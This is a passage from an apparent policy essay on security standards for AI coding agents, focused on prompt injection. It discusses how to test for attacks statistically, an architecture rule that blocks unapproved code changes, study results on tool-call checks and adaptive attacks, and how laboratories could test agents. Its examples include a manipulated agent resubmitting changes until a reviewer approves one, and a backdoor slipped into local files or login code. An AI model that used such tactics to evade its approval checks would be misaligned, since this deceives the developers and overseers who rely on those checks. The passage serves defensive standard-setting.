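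The statistics then apply again, but each trial takes far more work. Three hundred one-day campaigns would take one person more than a year. Thirty campaigns with no successful attack would support only the claim that attacks succeed in fewer than about 10% of campaigns. The campaigns also wouldn't be fully independent if the same people ran them all, since a team that misses a trick once will probably miss it again. Automated attackers need less human labor, but they can fail in the way *RAISED* describes.

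A fixed public test set makes these problems worse. Vendors can train on it, deliberately or because the attacks end up in data collected from the internet, and the agent may then resist those 300 texts and little else. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A security limit is useful only if it applies to the wider population of similar attacks.

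Old attacks also become less useful as tests when models improve. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Resistance to attacks written for an older, weaker model is therefore little evidence that a new model is secure.

Laboratories could keep their attacks secret. NIST started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that uses test data developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. But a vendor that fails needs to see the successful attack to fix the problem or dispute the verdict, so a laboratory would have to retire each attack it reveals and keep writing new ones.

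### An architecture requirement

> The agent's software shall not let a change reach the project's shared code until a project member has approved that exact change on a screen the agent can't operate. This shall hold whatever the model outputs. The agent passes if a tester who chooses the tool calls in place of the model can't get an unapproved change into the shared code.

The tester assumes that the attacker already controls the model, so the test doesn't depend on finding text that would compromise it. The tester replaces the model with a simple program and sends whatever tool calls they like. If an unapproved change gets through, the agent fails the test, and the vendor can find and correct the code responsible.

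The draft covers the result, so it applies however the agent submits the change. If it said only that the "submit" tool must ask for approval, the agent could use a command shell and the repository token instead. The simplest way to comply is probably to keep the token where the agent can't reach it. The phrase "that exact change" rules out showing the developer one edit and submitting another, and it also rules out an "always allow" button. The remaining loophole is that the agent can still edit files on the developer's own computer, and the developer may later submit the backdoor along with their own work.

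A simpler clause, such as "the agent shall check each tool call against a policy", would be too weak, because designs that differ widely in how many attacks they stop would all satisfy it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares four such designs on 33 attack variants, each of which would do something unauthorised if nothing stopped it. The variants use tricks such as disguised file paths and extra email recipients. A list of permitted tools let through 27 of them, simple checks on the details of each call let through 18, more careful checks let through 6, and checks tied to the user's task let through only 1.

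They also tested the strictest design with two small open models. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, and the check let through 1.3% and 7.7%. The check therefore protected the agent fairly well even when the model usually proposed the attacker's action. However, the test used fixed attacks and models much weaker than the current leading ones.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while a filter written in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter only had to keep planted secrets out of the model's answers, which is much easier to code than recognising a backdoor.

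### Harm within permitted actions

If the enforcing code is correct, an architecture rule guarantees that a particular action can't happen without approval, even if the vendor replaces the model. The guarantee doesn't cover actions the rule allows. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully compromised model behind the strictest check still did something unauthorised in 23.1% of cases, such as writing a false report or putting a phishing link in an email it was allowed to send. They conclude that more checks on the details of tool calls can't reduce this rate.

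They rate the remaining harm as low, averaging 0.69 out of 10, but that figure would be misleading for the coding agent. The severity scale depends on the tool, not the content, so writing a file scores 3 whatever the file contains. A backdoor in the login code would score the same as a wrong date in a report.

Human approval is supposed to deal with what the rule allows, but users approve most of what an agent shows them. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of malicious changes, and a manipulated agent can keep submitting new versions. If each review is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the software blocks the agent after three requests, the chance falls to 27%. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a human reviewer without a software check eventually failed against a model that kept submitting requests, and a fixed limit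 on requests helped. The simulation assumed the reviewer's behaviour rather than measuring it. Still, a limit on requests is easy to test, and adding one would improve the draft clause.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* similarly concludes that access control and confinement leave a risk that only overseeing the running agent can address. For the coding agent, this oversight could mean looking for unexplained changes to login code after the changes have been approved.

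### Should standards set such rules now?

CAISI asked for comments on agent security in early 2026, and respondents disagreed about timing. However, they widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that existing security principles still apply but need adapting, according to NIST's overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

TechNet (2026), which represents technology executives, wants standards bodies to wait before prescribing designs. It argues that rigid or premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which techniques are best, and prefers guidelines that define measurable outcomes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that two banking associations asked for voluntary guidance that doesn't favour a technology. It also reports that the software group BSA objected that agents switch between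 tools in ways that make fixed policies difficult to enforce, which bears directly on architecture rules. ETSI's working group also cited a lack of settled practice when it left AI browsers out of its standard.

In *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Siskind, Shea and Chernin of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, call for minimum engineering requirements on what an agent has authority to do and how it calls tools. They want federal purchasing rules to make these requirements compulsory. They also want interim guidance, because agencies are already using agents while NIST's controls are unfinished. Their proposals are for government systems, but a vendor selling coding agents to the public also lacks finished NIST controls to work from.

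Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike are among the companies that consider at least one layer of enforcement outside the model necessary. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security software and could profit from a rule requiring this, while Perplexity's browser would have to comply with it. The companies' support for the principle in a consultation does not amount to a request for a mandate. Nannini and colleagues go further for high-risk systems, because they interpret the AI Act as requiring such limits.

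TechNet's warning is convincing for a clause that names a technique. If a standard had required a particular injection filter in 2024, vendors might still be installing it after attackers had learned to get past it. A clause that required CaMeL's two-model design would force every vendor to accept that design's loss of usefulness, even if someone found a better method. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that a mandated enforcement layer could give a lasting advantage to the company whose design the standard adopts. They also expect courts, insurers and government buyers to treat a voluntary NIST standard as more or less compulsory.

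The warning applies much less to the draft clause on approvals, which specifies a result and leaves the method to the vendor. TechNet's examples of suitable objectives include "preventing unauthorized tool invocation", and the draft clause is close to a testable version of that. The performance limits that TechNet favours depend on measurement, which it describes as one of the most underdeveloped areas in agent security, so a committee that waited for settled practice would wait longest for the kind of requirement TechNet prefers.

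There is still good reason not to overestimate security checks that run outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to attack these checks with full knowledge of their policies, and noted in June that nobody yet knew whether they would withstand a strong attack of this kind. A standard could require the checks now, as long as it also required testers to attack them and didn't treat their presence as proof of security.

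### What laboratories would need

Two competent laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same product. They usually would when checking for default passwords, but they often wouldn't on the 300-attack test, even if both did everything right. An agent with a true attack success rate of 0.2%, well below the limit, has a 55% chance of getting through 300 attacks without a failure, so two laboratories would disagree about half the time. If the test instead used ten times as many independent attacks and allowed up to 20 of the 3,000 to succeed, the same agent would pass almost every time, and an agent with a 1% attack success rate would still fail at least 95% of the time.

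Laboratories also have to test the same thing. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of attacks on a model called Jev, fixed the exact model version, treated any mismatch as a failure, and logged every request and response. For some experiments, it used only cases in which the model chose a safe action in at least three of five runs without an attack. A laboratory testing the coding agent would need a similar baseline. Otherwise, if the agent sometimes breaks the login code on its own, the laboratory could mistake that for the effect of an attack.

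Testers' competence is harder to standardise. A password scanner gives much the same result whoever runs it, but in CAISI's experiment the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% because the attackers were better. If vendors can choose their laboratory, they have a reason to choose one with less skilled testers. Accreditation bodies could give every laboratory the same set of agents with hidden weaknesses and compare how many weaknesses each laboratory finds.

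There is little official guidance to build on so far. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing and refers readers elsewhere for the difficulties specific to testing agents. Siskind and colleagues propose a national testing centre for agents, with shared resources for agencies that can't do the work themselves.

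Both sides of the timing dispute accept that one test isn't enough. Siskind and colleagues want tests repeated after significant changes to the model or its configuration, and TechNet wants continuous evaluation. How much a laboratory has to repeat depends on the kind of requirement:

| Change to the coding agent | Process | Performance | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Attack the agent again | Repeat the whole test | Nothing, if the enforcing code is the same |
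| New vendor instructions in the prompt | Attack the agent again | Repeat the whole test | Nothing, if the enforcing code is the same |
| New tool | Add any new sources of outside text and attack through them | Repeat the test with the tool connected | Test every new route to the shared code |
| New approval screen | Review the risk assessment | Usually nothing | Repeat the test |

If the vendor rents its model, the supplier may replace that model several times a year. Each replacement would invalidate the performance result. Because each campaign takes one working day, the laboratory might not finish the new test before the next replacement.
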